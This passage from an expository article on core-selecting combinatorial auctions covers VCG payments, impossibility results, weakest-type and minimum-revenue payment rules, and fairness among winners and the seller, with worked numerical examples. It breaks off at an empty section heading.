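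Being in the core does not guarantee the seller much revenue. In an example from Maniyar, a seller has three identical licences, and two buyers want one each, at values of 10 and 8. There are enough licences for everyone, so VCG charges nothing, and this outcome is in the core because no losing bidder is offering more. An outcome that gives the seller and each buyer a payoff of 6 is also in the core. When the VCG outcome is in the core, it is the core outcome that is best for the buyers and worst for the seller.

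### The impossibility theorem

By the uniqueness argument above, no other efficient rule can be truthful and always reach the core on a regular domain. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, prove that the impossibility remains even if bidders need not report their true values and only the outcome of their strategic bidding has to lie in the core of the true game.

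They look at Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy is the best on average given what that bidder believes about the others. In their model, the bidders' private information is independent, and a bidder of the lowest type values everything at zero. If an auction's equilibrium outcome is in the true core for every possible set of values, they show, then everyone's payoffs are the same as under VCG. The proof has three steps:

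1. In a core outcome, the participants other than buyer i must receive at least v(N without i) between them. This leaves at most v(N) − v(N without i) for buyer i, which is the VCG payoff. So no buyer ever gets more than under VCG.
2. Core outcomes are efficient, so the auction always chooses the same allocation as VCG. By a result known as payoff equivalence, two auctions with the same allocation give each type of bidder the same expected payoff, apart from a constant. Here the constant is zero, because a bidder of the lowest type gets nothing in either auction.
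3. Each buyer's payoff is therefore never above the VCG payoff but equal to it on average. This is only possible if the two are always equal, except perhaps for a set of types with probability zero.

If VCG is outside the core for some range of values, no auction reaches the core in equilibrium for all of them. This broader version of the theorem requires independence, but the version limited to rules that make truthful bidding a dominant strategy does not. Othman and Sandholm had already reached the same conclusion for those rules in *Envy Quotes and the Iterated Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auction* (2010). They also designed a multi-round auction whose prices converge to the core of the true values, but it relies on a model of how bidders respond to price hints.

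Even when the VCG outcome is in the core, the theorem rules out every other core outcome. In the three-licence example, no efficient and truthful auction can reliably deliver the equal split of 6 each. Nor can such an auction always charge market-clearing prices. Suppose two bidders have nearly the same values for four identical licences: 4 for one licence, 7 for two, 9 for three and 10 for all four. The efficient allocation gives them two each, and VCG charges each bidder 10 − 7 = 3, or 1.50 per licence. At that price both bidders would want a third licence, which would add 2 to their value, so the market-clearing price is at least 2. An auction that always charged market-clearing prices would always reach the core but would differ from VCG here, so by the theorem it cannot be both efficient and truthful.

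Rules that choose the smallest payments in the core of the submitted bids do not contradict the theorem, because those bids may differ from bidders' true values. Goeree and Lien calculate that the outcome of one such rule can be further from the true core than the VCG outcome.

### What the auctioneer already knows

Both the uniqueness argument and the impossibility theorem assume that a buyer might value everything at zero. The auctioneer often has reason to think otherwise. For example, a carrier that has already built a network in a region is unlikely to find more spectrum there worthless. In *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, Siddharth Prasad, Maria-Florina Balcan and Tuomas Sandholm show that such knowledge can make a truthful core rule possible again.

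Their starting point is a change to the VCG formula. VCG compares the actual outcome with one in which buyer i is absent. The weakest-type rule compares it with one in which buyer i is present but has the least competitive valuation that the auctioneer considers possible:

payment of buyer i = (highest total value with i at its weakest possible type) − (total value the other buyers receive in the chosen allocation).

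The first term still does not depend on buyer i's own bid, so truthful bidding remains best. Buyer i also cannot lose by taking part, because the buyer's true valuation is at least as competitive as the weakest one. If the set of possible valuations is closed and convex, no efficient, truthful and individually rational rule can charge any buyer more.

In the two-item example, suppose the auctioneer knows in advance that a is worth at least 1 to buyer 2 and b is worth at least 1 to buyer 3. If buyer 2 had the weakest type, the best total value would be 1 + 2 = 3. Buyer 3 receives a value of 2 in the chosen allocation, so buyer 2 pays 3 − 2 = 1. Buyer 3 also pays 1, and the total payment of 2 is just enough to be in the core.

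The revised theorem replaces VCG payments with weakest-type payments. If these are outside the core for the true values, no truthful core-selecting rule exists, because every core outcome would charge some buyer more than a truthful rule can. If they are strictly inside the core, there are infinitely many truthful core-selecting rules. Had the auctioneer known that the two single items were worth at least 1.50 each, the weakest-type payments would have totalled 3. A truthful rule could then have charged less by setting the first term of the formula between its VCG and weakest-type values. With no prior knowledge, the weakest type is a bidder who values everything at zero, and the revised theorem reduces to the original.

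But even if the auctioneer knows a good deal about buyers' values, a truthful core rule may not exist. If buyer 1 valued the pair at 3 instead of 2, core payments would have to total 3, but the limits of 1 would still yield only 1 from each winner. In the paper's larger example, with three items, the three winners bid 20 each and VCG charges them 10 each. The auctioneer knows that one winner's value is at least 17 and another's is at least 15, which raises the payments to 10, 17 and 15. The first two payments total 27, but the core requires 28, so no truthful core rule exists. The limits also have to be correct. If a were worth only 0.50 to buyer 2, a rule that charged 1 for it would drive buyer 2 away.

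### Bidders who also sell

In an ordinary auction, complementary goods can push VCG out of the core. In Rostek and Yoder's model, where bidders can also sell, differences among the bidders matter more than complementarity, as an example with a single good shows. The auctioneer has one unit. A quantity q is worth 4q − q²/2 to bidders 1 and 2 and 2q − q²/2 to bidder 3, where a negative q means a sale. In the efficient allocation, bidder 3 sells one unit and bidders 1 and 2 receive one unit each.

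With these values, the total gain is 4.50, and removing any one bidder would reduce it to 3.75. Each bidder's VCG payoff is therefore 0.75, which leaves the auctioneer with 2.25. Bidders 1 and 2 pay 2.75 each, and bidder 3 receives 3.25 for the unit it sells. In effect, the auctioneer buys a unit for 3.25 and resells it for 2.75. The auctioneer could avoid this loss by cancelling the auction and selling its own unit to bidder 1 for 2.50, which would make both of them 0.25 better off.

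The problem comes from the trade between bidders 2 and 3. They could have gained from trading before the auction, and VCG has to subsidise the trade to keep both of them truthful. Bidders never have a reason to leave as a group without the auctioneer, because VCG already gives them at least what they could make among themselves. But the auctioneer pays for this and may want to break away.

Conversely, the VCG outcome can be in the core even when some bidders see the goods as complements. Rostek and Yoder show that this is guaranteed if the bidders have no gains from trade among themselves before the auction and substitute between goods in similar ways. The second condition requires that the matrices of second derivatives of their valuations commute, which means that there is a common set of packages that every bidder values separately. With spectrum in Chicago and Los Angeles, one package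 might be one unit in each city, and another might be a swap of a unit in one city for a unit in the other. A bidder who wants national coverage and a bidder who is happy with either city disagree about whether the licences are complements. But if both value the two packages separately, the auction works like an ordinary auction for those packages.

If either condition fails, a truthful auction may be unable to produce a core outcome. For any valuations, some initial holdings put the VCG outcome outside the core for some group of participants. If the initial holdings are inefficient, some quantity for sale does the same. The impossibility theorem extends to these auctions, so no other truthful rule would do better. Core outcomes are therefore less likely when the main purpose of an auction is to correct a poor existing allocation, as it was in the FCC's incentive auction. Rostek and Yoder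 prove their main results for divisible goods with strictly concave valuations, and conjecture that similar results hold for indivisible goods.

### VCG surpluses and empty cores

In an exchange, or when towns share a water supply, there is no seller to keep what the others do not receive. VCG gives each participant their marginal contribution mᵢ, and an operator keeps any surplus or covers any deficit. The operator's budget is therefore linked to the core in a simple way.

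As in the first step of the impossibility proof, nobody's core payoff can exceed their marginal contribution mᵢ, because the others must receive at least v(N without i). If the core is non-empty, adding this up over all participants gives v(N) ≤ the sum of the mᵢ, so the total available to distribute is at most what VCG pays out. If VCG makes a surplus, then, the core is empty. If the core is non-empty, VCG either loses money or breaks even. When it breaks even, the VCG division is the only one in the core, because nobody can receive more and giving anyone less would leave part of v(N) undistributed.

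In the 90/120 game, each player adds 120 − 90 = 30, so VCG pays out 90 of the 120 and the operator keeps 30. For the three towns, this means each pays 70, or 210 in total for a supply that costs 180. In the exchange where three traders hold one good each, nobody adds anything, because any two can make 90 without the third, so VCG pays out nothing and the operator keeps all 90. Both games have empty cores, as the test predicts. In the earlier sale between one owner and one buyer, by contrast, every split of the gain is in the core, and VCG loses money.

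For a superadditive game with three players, the test also works in reverse. The marginal contributions add up to 3·v(N) minus the values of the three pairs, so they total at least v(N) exactly when Wolansky's condition for a non-empty core holds. With more players, a VCG deficit doesn't guarantee a non-empty core. Suppose all four players are worth 100, any three are worth 70, any two of players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 70, and all other coalitions are worth 0. Each player adds 30, so VCG pays out 120 and loses 20. The core is empty because players 1, 2 and 3 would need at least 105 between them to stop any two of them from leaving, and only 100 is available.

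Matsushima (2011), in *Efficient Combinatorial Exchanges*, obtains a two-way result by ignoring the smaller coalitions. His "marginal core" contains the divisions that no coalition of n − 1 of the n players would block, and it is non-empty exactly when

(n − 1)·v(N) ≥ the sum of v(N without i) over all players i.

This is the condition that the marginal contributions total at least v(N), rearranged. Matsushima applies it to expected values, before the players learn what the goods are worth to them. He also treats any goods the planner owns as unprotected, so n − 1 players could take them.

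His result applies not only to VCG but to any efficient exchange in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and everyone expects to gain from taking part. The most a planner can expect to earn from such an exchange is zero or negative if and only if the marginal core is non-empty. If the planner owns everything, as in an auction, the marginal core is empty and the planner earns money. If two traders own everything, the planner's expected loss can equal the entire expected gain from trade.

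The "if and only if" depends on a condition that Matsushima calls Efficient Endowment. Every player must have some possible valuation that makes it efficient for them to keep exactly what they own, whatever the others' values. Without this condition, the planner may do better than the marginal core implies. For example, when partners own nearly equal shares of a business, the efficient outcome gives the whole business to the partner who values it most, so it is never efficient for a partner to keep just their own share. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that such partners can dissolve their partnership efficiently, with truthful reporting in equilibrium and a balanced budget.

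### Giving up efficiency as well

Every rule so far has put the goods where they are worth most. A truthful auction can often raise more money if the seller drops this requirement. In the two-item example, the seller could set a reserve price of 1 on each item and apply VCG as if each were worth 1 to the seller. If buyer 2 were absent, the seller would keep a, so buyer 2 now pays 1, and so does buyer 3. These payments are the same as under the weakest-type rule, but the seller doesn't need to know anything about the buyers. But if a were worth only 0.50 to buyer 2, the seller would keep it and that value would be lost. Goeree and Lien note that large reserve prices can also be politically awkward, because unsold licences may seem to hold back new technology.

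A fixed reserve price also doesn't guarantee a core outcome. If buyer 1 valued the pair at 3, core payments would have to total 3, but buyers 2 and 3 would still pay only 1 each. Gagan Goel and co-authors, and separately Evangelos Markakis and Artem Tsikiridis, have designed truthful auctions whose revenue approximates that of a core outcome. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* objects that efficiency is one of the main reasons for wanting core-selecting auctions. Whenever such an auction allocates the goods inefficiently, its outcome is outside the core however much revenue it raises, because all the participants together could create more value and share the gain.

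## Choosing payments in the core of the submitted bids

The opposite choice is to require payments in the core and give up truthfulness. The winners then pay enough that there is no better offer among the bids, and the designer tries to minimize what bidders can gain by bidding untruthfully. Robert Day, Paul Milgrom, S. Raghavan and Peter Cramton developed this approach in the 2000s. It became the usual way to set prices in the combinatorial clock auction, which ends with a round of sealed package bids. Bünz, Lubin and Seuken (2022), in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, report that governments have held more than 15 spectrum auctions in this format, raising over $20 billion.

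### Why put stability first

Economists usually treat truthfulness as a fixed requirement, like the number of licences for sale. Day and Milgrom object that this gives too much weight to an imperfect theory of behaviour, since real bidders range from naive to sophisticated. They prefer to measure how far a rule departs from truthfulness and weigh that against the rule's merits.

Day and Milgrom cite as a precedent the matching of workers to employers, such as new doctors to hospitals. No stable matching procedure makes honest reporting the best strategy for both sides. But Alvin Roth and colleagues found in field studies and laboratory experiments that people kept using stable procedures long after abandoning unstable ones. Day and Milgrom admit that this evidence covers only a few matching procedures and no auctions.

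The core of the submitted bids may differ from the core of the bidders' true values. Supporters of core-selecting rules reply that a losing bidder can complain that its written offer was higher, but cannot prove a value it never reported.

A core-selecting rule can still charge a winner embarrassingly less than it bid. Day and Milgrom recall that "heads rolled" in New Zealand after second-price spectrum auctions in which the highest bid was sometimes orders of magnitude above the second. A core-selecting rule could have charged the same prices, because the second-highest bid is a core price for a single item.

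Another argument for core payments concerns bidders who use false names. Suppose the seller insists on at least VCG revenue, even if several bidders are really one firm. The payoffs of any group T of bidders must then total at most v(N) − v(N without T), which is what a single firm with their combined bids would receive under VCG. Since all the payoffs add up to v(N), this is equivalent to the core condition that everyone outside T receives at least v(N without T). An efficient auction therefore meets the seller's demand exactly when it is core-selecting.

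### What each group of winners must pay

The core conditions in the earlier sections were about payoffs. To set prices, it is easier to write them as conditions on payments. Take a group T of winners. The seller and all the other bidders must jointly receive at least what they could make without T. Payments between the seller and these other bidders cancel out, which leaves

total paid by T ≥ (highest total value the other bidders could reach if T were absent) − (total value the other bidders receive in the chosen allocation).

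This is the VCG formula with a group in place of a single buyer, and *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* describes core payments as "group VCG prices". If T has one member, that winner must pay at least its VCG payment. The core also requires that no winner pay more than it bid.

Consider an auction of two items, a and b. Local bidder 1 bids 4 for a, local bidder 2 bids 12 for b, and a global bidder bids 10 for the pair. The two local bidders win, with a total value of 16. The conditions on their payments p₁ and p₂ are:

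- p₁ ≥ 12 − 12 = 0, because without local 1 the best use of the items is still to give b to local 2.
- p₂ ≥ 10 − 4 = 6, because without local 2 the global bidder would win.
- p₁ + p₂ ≥ 10, because without both of them the global bidder would win.
- p₁ ≤ 4 and p₂ ≤ 12.

VCG charges the local bidders (0, 6). Each payment meets its individual condition, but the total is 4 short of the global bidder's offer. The local bidders could instead pay their bids, (4, 12), since paying bids always gives a core outcome. Many other core outcomes lie between these two. The minimum-revenue core contains the core payments with the smallest total, here 10. Local 1 can then pay anything from 0 to 4, and local 2 pays the rest.

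### The largest gain from a false bid

Day and Milgrom's main result measures how much a bidder could gain by misreporting. Fix the bids of everybody except bidder i, and let mᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i) be i's VCG payoff, calculated from i's true values and the others' bids. Then, under any core-selecting rule,

largest gain from misreporting = mᵢ − (i's payoff from a truthful bid).

The proof has two parts.

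1. Bidder i can never get more than mᵢ. As in the first step of the impossibility proof, the seller and the other bidders receive at least v(N without i) between them, whatever i bids. Their payoffs and i's true payoff total at most v(N), which leaves at most mᵢ for bidder i.
2. Bidder i can get mᵢ. Suppose i lowers its bid on every package by mᵢ. The efficient allocation now has a reported value of v(N) − mᵢ = v(N without i), so it ties with the best allocation that excludes i. If ties go to i, or if i lowers its bids by slightly less, i wins. No core-selecting rule charges a winner more than it bid, so i keeps at least the mᵢ that it took off.

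The truthful bid and the VCG rule lead to the same allocation, so the gain also equals i's core payment minus its VCG payment. Adding this up over all bidders gives

sum of the largest gains = total revenue − total VCG payments.

For a given set of bids, the second term is the same under every rule, so the rules that minimise the sum of the gains are those that minimise revenue. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, had already proposed minimising total payments to limit manipulation. In the local-local-global auction, the gains total 16 − 6 = 10 if the winners pay their bids, and 10 − 6 = 4 at any point in the minimum-revenue core. When VCG payments are in the core, they are the only minimum-revenue payments and the gains are all zero.

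The value to a seller of giving up revenue to improve incentives depends on what the sum measures. Each term is the most that one bidder could gain by misreporting if it knew all the other bids and nobody else misreported. Bidders may not be able to achieve these gains at the same time. If local 1 and local 2 both made their largest cuts, they would bid 0 and 6, and the global bidder would win.

### Truncation

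Lowering the bid on every package by the same amount is called truncation. Suppose a bidder values item a at 10 and items a and b together at 15. If it lowers both bids by 3, to 7 and 12, its bids still correctly show that adding b is worth 5. They distort only the comparison between winning something and winning nothing. A bidder who lowered just one of the two bids might end up with the wrong package.

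By the theorem, a bidder always has a best reply that is a truncation, and it cannot do better by bidding under several names. But the best amount to subtract from its bids depends on the other bids, and a bidder who subtracts too much wins nothing.

If the bidders know one another's values, they can use truncation to reach the core of the true game. Suppose the local bidders in the example have values of 4 and 12, and the global bidder has a value of 10. The local bidders expect to pay 2 and 8, so they bid those amounts, and the global bidder bids 10. If ties go to the local bidders, every core-selecting rule must charge them 2 and 8, because they have to pay 10 between them and neither can pay more than it bid. Neither can win with a lower bid, and the global bidder could win only by paying more than its value of 10. Day and Milgrom prove that the same construction works for every bidder-optimal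 core outcome. A core outcome is bidder-optimal if no other core outcome makes one bidder better off without making another worse off.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns bidders with private information. Bids of 1 and 9 would also be an equilibrium, as would 4 and 6. The local bidders have to settle on the same equilibrium without talking, though each prefers those in which the other pays more.

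### Revenue when another bidder joins

Under VCG, an extra bidder can reduce revenue to zero. The minimum core revenue can also fall when bids rise, although Day and Milgrom state that it never does and that a seller who uses a minimum-revenue rule therefore has no reason to disqualify anyone.

Suppose there are three items, a, b and c. Bidder 1 offers 11 for a, and bidder 2 offers 11 for b. Bidder 4 offers 10 for a and c together, and bidder 5 offers 10 for b and c together. Bidders 1 and 2 win, and c is unsold. Bidder 1 must pay at least 10, or the seller would rather deal with bidder 4. Bidder 2 must also pay at least 10, because of bidder 5, so the minimum revenue is 20.

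Now bidder 3 joins and offers 5 for c. The efficient allocation gives a, b and c to bidders 1, 2 and 3. Bidders 1 and 3 must together pay at least 10, and so must bidders 2 and 3. Both conditions hold if each bidder pays 5, and the minimum revenue falls to 15 because bidder 3's payment counts toward both conditions. The seller would therefore earn more by excluding bidder 3.

The published argument keeps the value of the grand coalition fixed while tracking the constraints. But bidder 3's offer raises that value, which loosens the limits on bidders 1 and 2 together. A core-selecting rule still protects the seller from the worst cases, because revenue cannot fall below the best combination of losing offers.

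### Computing core payments

Day and Raghavan compute core payments by constraint generation, which adds the coalitions' constraints only as they are needed. Cramton and Day later added a step that picks a single point from the minimum-revenue core, the one closest to a chosen reference point. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Find the winners, and start with a short list of constraints, such as each winner's VCG payment.
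2. Find the smallest total payment r that satisfies the constraints on the list.
3. Among the payments that satisfy the list and add up to r, find those closest to the reference point.
4. Lower all of each winner's bids by that winner's current payoff, and solve the allocation problem again with these adjusted bids.
5. If the best total is more than r, add the constraint for the coalition that achieves it and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

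Step 4 finds the strongest objection to the provisional payments. A winner with a payoff of 6 will join a rival coalition only if it keeps at least 6, so it can offer the seller at most its bid minus 6. After the winners' bids are reduced in this way, the highest total is the most that any coalition could pay the seller.

An auction from *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* illustrates the steps. The winners of items a, b and c bid 20 each, and their VCG payments, which serve as the reference point, are 10 each. The losing bids are 28 for a and b, 26 for a and c, 23 for b and c, 41 for all three items, and 10 for each item alone.

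In the first round, the winners pay 30 in total, and the bidder who wants everything objects by offering 41. The new constraint raises the total to 41, and the closest payments are about 13.67 each. In the second round, the bidder who wants a and b offers 28, and the winner of c can add 13.67, for a total of 41.67. The procedure adds the constraint that the winners of a and b must together pay at least 28, and the payments become 14, 14 and 13. Nobody can now offer more than 41, so the procedure stops without having generated the constraints from the offers of 26 and 23.

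In the paper's simulations, with 64 or 128 items and 250 or 500 bids, this procedure took a geometric mean of 1.7 seconds. The slowest case took nearly nine minutes.

### One auction under several rules

Many different sets of payments usually minimise revenue within the core, and the choice among them can matter a great deal to the bidders. Erdil and Klemperer (2009), in *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, mention experiments in which the minimum core revenue was about ten times the VCG revenue. In such cases, switching from one minimum-revenue rule to another could shift as much as 90% of the total payment from one bidder to another.

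The table shows the results of several payment rules in the local-local-global auction with bids of 4, 12 and 10. The fourth column gives the most that each local bidder could gain by misreporting. The last column gives the drop in each local bidder's payment as a fraction of a very small cut in its bid.

| Rule | Local 1 pays | Local 2 pays | Largest gains (local 1, local 2) | Share of a small cut saved (local 1, local 2) |
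|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG (outside the core) | 0 | 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pay-as-bid | 4 | 12 | 4, 6 | 1, 1 |
| VCG-nearest | 2 | 8 | 2, 2 | 0.50, 0 |
| Bid-nearest | 1 | 9 | 1, 3 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Zero-nearest | 4 | 6 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Proportional | 2.50 | 7.50 | 2.50, 1.50 | 0.47, 0.16 |
| Shapley-nearest | 3.50 | 6.50 | 3.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0 |

The last five rules all raise 10, so their largest gains all add up to 4.

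**VCG-nearest**, also known as the quadratic rule, picks the minimum-revenue payments with the smallest Euclidean distance from the VCG payments. Day and Cramton proposed it in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2008), and it is the rule auctioneers use most. In the example, the VCG payments total 4 less than the core requires, so each of the two winners pays 2 more than its VCG payment. The rule always gives a single answer, which standard software can compute. It is meant to stay as close as possible to a truthful rule, but Erdil and Klemperer point out that the incentive theorem gives no reason to prefer it, since every minimum-revenue point has the same sum of gains.

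**Bid-nearest** gives each winner the same discount off their bid, here 3. **The proportional rule** gives each winner the same percentage discount, so both pay 62.5% of their bids.

**Zero-nearest** makes the payments as equal as the core allows. Equal payments would be 5 each, but local 1 bid only 4, so it pays its whole bid and local 2 pays 6. Bünz and colleagues note that in Day and Cramton's simulations with truthful bids, starting from zero favoured bidders with higher values, as it does here.

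Bünz and colleagues fit all these rules into one formula. Each rule has a reference payment rᵢ and a weight wᵢ for each winner, and it picks the minimum-revenue payments that minimise

the sum over all winners i of (pᵢ − rᵢ)² / wᵢᵃ.

A larger weight moves a winner's payment further from the reference point, and the exponent *a* strengthens or weakens this effect. With equal weights, the formula gives VCG-nearest, bid-nearest or zero-nearest, depending on the reference point. With a reference point of zero, weights equal to the bids and *a* = 1, it gives the proportional rule. Bünz and colleagues combine different reference points, weights and exponents to get 366 rules to compare.

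Canada's 2019 spectrum auction used VCG-nearest and weighted each winner by the reserve prices of the items it won. If the reserve price of b were three times that of a, local 2 would cover three quarters of the missing 4, and the payments would be (1, 9). The auctioneer sets the reserve prices, so a bidder cannot influence its weight by changing its bid on the package it wins. Bünz and colleagues know of no theoretical analysis of this rule.

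When the goods are divisible, an auctioneer can also use shadow prices to choose payments in the core. Csáji and Csercsik (2026), in *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks*, study auctions of gas pipeline capacity in which bidders name the points where their gas enters and leaves the network. A linear program chooses the routes, and its shadow prices determine what the bidders pay. The outcome is always in the core, for much the same reason as in Owen's production games. The auctioneer earns the scarcity value of the full pipelines, and nothing if there is no congestion. The rule is not designed to minimise revenue.

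### Small cuts and reference rules

Erdil and Klemperer doubt that a payment rule should minimise the largest possible gain, because to achieve that gain a bidder must lower its bid almost to the point where it would lose. Under VCG-nearest, local 2 could bid 6 instead of 12 and save 2. But if the global bidder then offered slightly more than 10, local 2 would lose the item and the payoff of 4 it would have had from bidding truthfully.

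A small cut is much safer. Suppose a bidder lowers its bid by a small amount ε under VCG-nearest and saves ε/2. The cut makes it lose the item only if the other bids are within ε of the level at which the outcome changes. The chance of this is roughly proportional to ε, and the bidder then forgoes a gain of at most ε. The expected loss is therefore proportional to ε², which is far smaller than the saving. Bidders in a complicated auction are also more likely to notice a small, safe deviation than to find the best one.

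Erdil and Klemperer therefore propose reference rules, which choose the minimum-revenue payments closest to a reference point that doesn't depend on the winners' bids. Suppose the local bidders bid 8 and 9 against the global bidder's 10. VCG-nearest charges them 4.50 and 5.50, and each saves half of any small cut in its bid. If the reference point is 5 each, a reference rule charges them 5 each, and neither can lower its payment with a small cut. If one of them bid less than 5, it would pay its whole bid and save all of any cut, while the other would save nothing. The fractions saved would then add up to 1, as they do under VCG-nearest. The sum is therefore never higher under the reference rule, as long as neither local bidder can outbid the global bidder alone.

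In the auction with bids of 4, 12 and 10, local 2 by itself outbids the global bidder, and the comparison reverses. Equal reference payments give the same result as zero-nearest, so if local 1 lowers its bid slightly, its payment falls by the full amount of the cut, compared with half under VCG-nearest. Erdil and Klemperer prove that some reference rule always does at least as well as VCG-nearest, but which one depends on the possible range of values. If only local 2 could bid more than 10, the right reference point would be (0, 10), which charges local 2 for everything. If both could, their proof uses a random choice between (0, 10) and (10, 0), which on average is no better than VCG-nearest.

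Bosshard and Seuken (2021), in *Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, look for a reference point that depends only weakly on the winners' bids. They use the Shapley value, which in the game among the three bidders is 3.33 for local 1 and 8.33 for local 2. Subtracting these values from the winners' bids gives payments of 0.67 and 3.67, which together are 5.67 short of the required 10. The winners split this shortfall equally and pay 3.50 and 6.50.

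When neither winner's payment reaches its bid, local 1 pays

p₁ = (10 + r₁ − r₂) / 2,

where r₁ and r₂ are the reference payments. If local 1 lowers its bid, VCG-nearest raises r₂ by the full amount of the cut, and local 1 saves half. With the Shapley reference point, r₁ falls by a sixth of the cut and r₂ rises by a third, so local 1 saves only a quarter. The advantage disappears for very small bidders. If local 1 bid less than a third of the global bid, it would pay its whole bid. The rule also depends on who counts as a player. If the seller is included too, the reference payments are 2.33 and 8.33, and the final payments are (2, 8), the same as under VCG-nearest.

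All these comparisons start from truthful bids and change one bid at a time, so they do not show how people would bid once everyone had adjusted to the rule.

### Using the weakest plausible bidder

The weakest-type payments from the previous section offer a better starting point if the auctioneer knows something about the bidders. Suppose it knows that a is worth at least 3 to local 1, but knows nothing about local 2. If local 1 had its weakest type, the best total value would be 3 + 12 = 15, so its weakest-type payment is 15 − 12 = 3 instead of 0. Local 2's payment is still 6. The two payments total 9, which is 1 less than the core requires.

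The new rules in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* choose the core payments with the smallest total that are no lower than the weakest-type payments. One of them, WT-nearest, picks the payments closest to the weakest-type payments and charges 3.50 and 6.50. Under these rules, a bidder's largest gain is its payment minus its weakest-type payment. These largest gains add up to 1 in this example, compared with 4 under the ordinary minimum-revenue rules, although the revenue is the same.

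Knowing the bidders' weakest types can also raise revenue. In the auction with three winners who bid 20 each, the weakest-type payments are 10, 17 and 15. WT-nearest raises the first to 11 and leaves the others unchanged, for a total of 43. The total under VCG-nearest is 41, and the gains under that rule total 11, compared with 1 under WT-nearest.

In the paper's simulations, more knowledge about the bidders steadily reduced the incentive to misreport but rarely removed it. With one known fact per bidder, weakest-type payments were in the core and VCG payments were outside it in 2% of auctions. With sixteen known facts, that share rose to about 4%. In 7.5% of the auctions, the VCG payments were in the core and totaled zero, so every ordinary minimum-revenue rule raised nothing. Weakest-type payments can raise revenue even in those cases.

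The facts in these simulations were artificial and always correct. A government would have to justify the limits it set for each company. According to the paper, the most pressing task for future work is to develop realistic models of what auctioneers know.

### Fairness among the winners

Several of these rules are meant to be fair, but each equalizes something different. Zero-nearest makes payments as nearly equal as possible, bid-nearest gives winners equal discounts, and the proportional rule charges them the same percentage of their bids. In the example, local 1 pays 4, 1 or 2.50, depending on which of these rules the designer chooses. *New Core-Selecting Payment Rules with Better Fairness and Incentive Properties* (Lubin, Bünz and Seuken, 2015) measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.

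Minimising revenue can leave a winner with no payoff. *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three winners bid 2 each for items a, b and c respectively. One loser offers 2 for a and b, and another offers 2 for b and c. The winners of a and b must therefore pay at least 2 between them, and so must the winners of b and c. Revenue is lowest when the winner of b pays 2 and the others pay nothing, because b's payment counts towards both requirements. The winners of a, b and c then have payoffs of 2, 0 and 2. In simulated auctions designed to resemble real markets, nearly 30% of winners had a payoff of zero under minimum-revenue pricing.

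Cheng and colleagues instead make the lowest payoff as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Their algorithm raises all the winners' payoffs from zero at the same rate. When a core constraint prevents some payoffs from rising further, those payoffs stay fixed and the others keep rising. In the example, every winner pays 1 and has a payoff of 1, and the seller receives 3 instead of 2.

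By Day and Milgrom's measure, this worsens the incentives because the bidders' largest gains add up to 3 instead of 2, but the largest gain for any one bidder falls from 2 to 1. The case for minimum revenue therefore depends on adding up the gains. A designer who worries about the bidder with the most to gain might prefer the fairer rule. A designer who wants to stay as close as possible to VCG would also choose payments that don't minimize revenue here, because the closest core payments are about 0.67, 1.33 and 0.67.

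Cheng and colleagues show that their rule gives each winner at least 1/k of the most it could receive in the core, where k is the number of winners. The winners as a group may receive much less than under minimum-revenue pricing, but they always keep at least 75% of that total with three winners and at least a third with ten. Both guarantees assume truthful bids. In the local-local-global auction the winners as a group lose nothing, since the rule gives each of the two a payoff of 3, the same as the bid-nearest rule.

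### Treating the seller as a player

All these rules divide the total payment among the bidders and are designed to keep the seller's revenue low. Maniyar objects that when the seller is a government, low revenue is a loss to the public, and holds that the division should be fair to the seller as well as the bidders.

Maniyar looks for a core division that is more equal than every other in the sense of Lorenz dominance. This means that, for every k, the k players with the lowest payoffs together receive at least as much as the k lowest would in any other core division. Many sets of divisions contain no such division, but Maniyar proves that the core contains exactly one if the buyers are substitutes, which is also the condition for VCG payments to be in the core.

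When the buyers are substitutes, a division is in the core as long as nobody's payoff is negative and no buyer i receives more than its marginal contribution mᵢ. One can therefore start from the VCG payoffs and move money from the richest buyers to the seller until they are level. The seller ends up with the number x that solves

x + (the sum over all buyers i of the smaller of x and mᵢ) = v(N),

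and each buyer receives either x or mᵢ, whichever is smaller. The seller always receives at least an equal share of the total and never less than any buyer.

In the earlier auction of three identical licences, the two buyers' marginal contributions are their full values of 10 and 8. The equation becomes x + x + x = 18, so each of the three players receives 6, and the buyers pay 4 and 2.

The division is not always equal. Suppose buyer 1 values a at 60, and buyers 2 and 3 value b at 40 and 30. The total value is 100. VCG gives the buyers their marginal contributions of 60, 10 and 0, and the seller gets the remaining 30. Moving 15 from buyer 1 to the seller leaves each of them with 45, while buyers 2 and 3 keep 10 and 0.

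If the buyers are not substitutes, there may be no most equal core division, but there is one in the local-local-global auction. It gives the seller 10, each local bidder 3 and the global bidder nothing. The payments that produce this division are again the bid-nearest payments.

If Maniyar's division were used as a payment rule based on bids, buyers would have a strong reason to misreport. In the licence example, the incentive theorem implies that the buyers could gain at most 4 and 2 by misreporting, which are the amounts they pay. If buyer 1 bid 1 instead of 10, the rule would calculate a marginal contribution of 1 and charge buyer 1 nothing for the licence. Buyer 2 could do the same, and the seller would again receive almost no revenue.

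Maniyar therefore assumes that everybody knows the values, and designs a game in which the goods are allocated efficiently and the players bargain only over payments. The seller proposes a division and the buyers respond in turn. A buyer who refuses leaves with an exit payment, which depends on the marginal contributions, the remaining surplus and the seller's proposal, and bargaining continues with the others. Although the rules do not specify the most equal division, every subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best available at every stage, leads to it.

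## Relaxing the core or paying a subsidy

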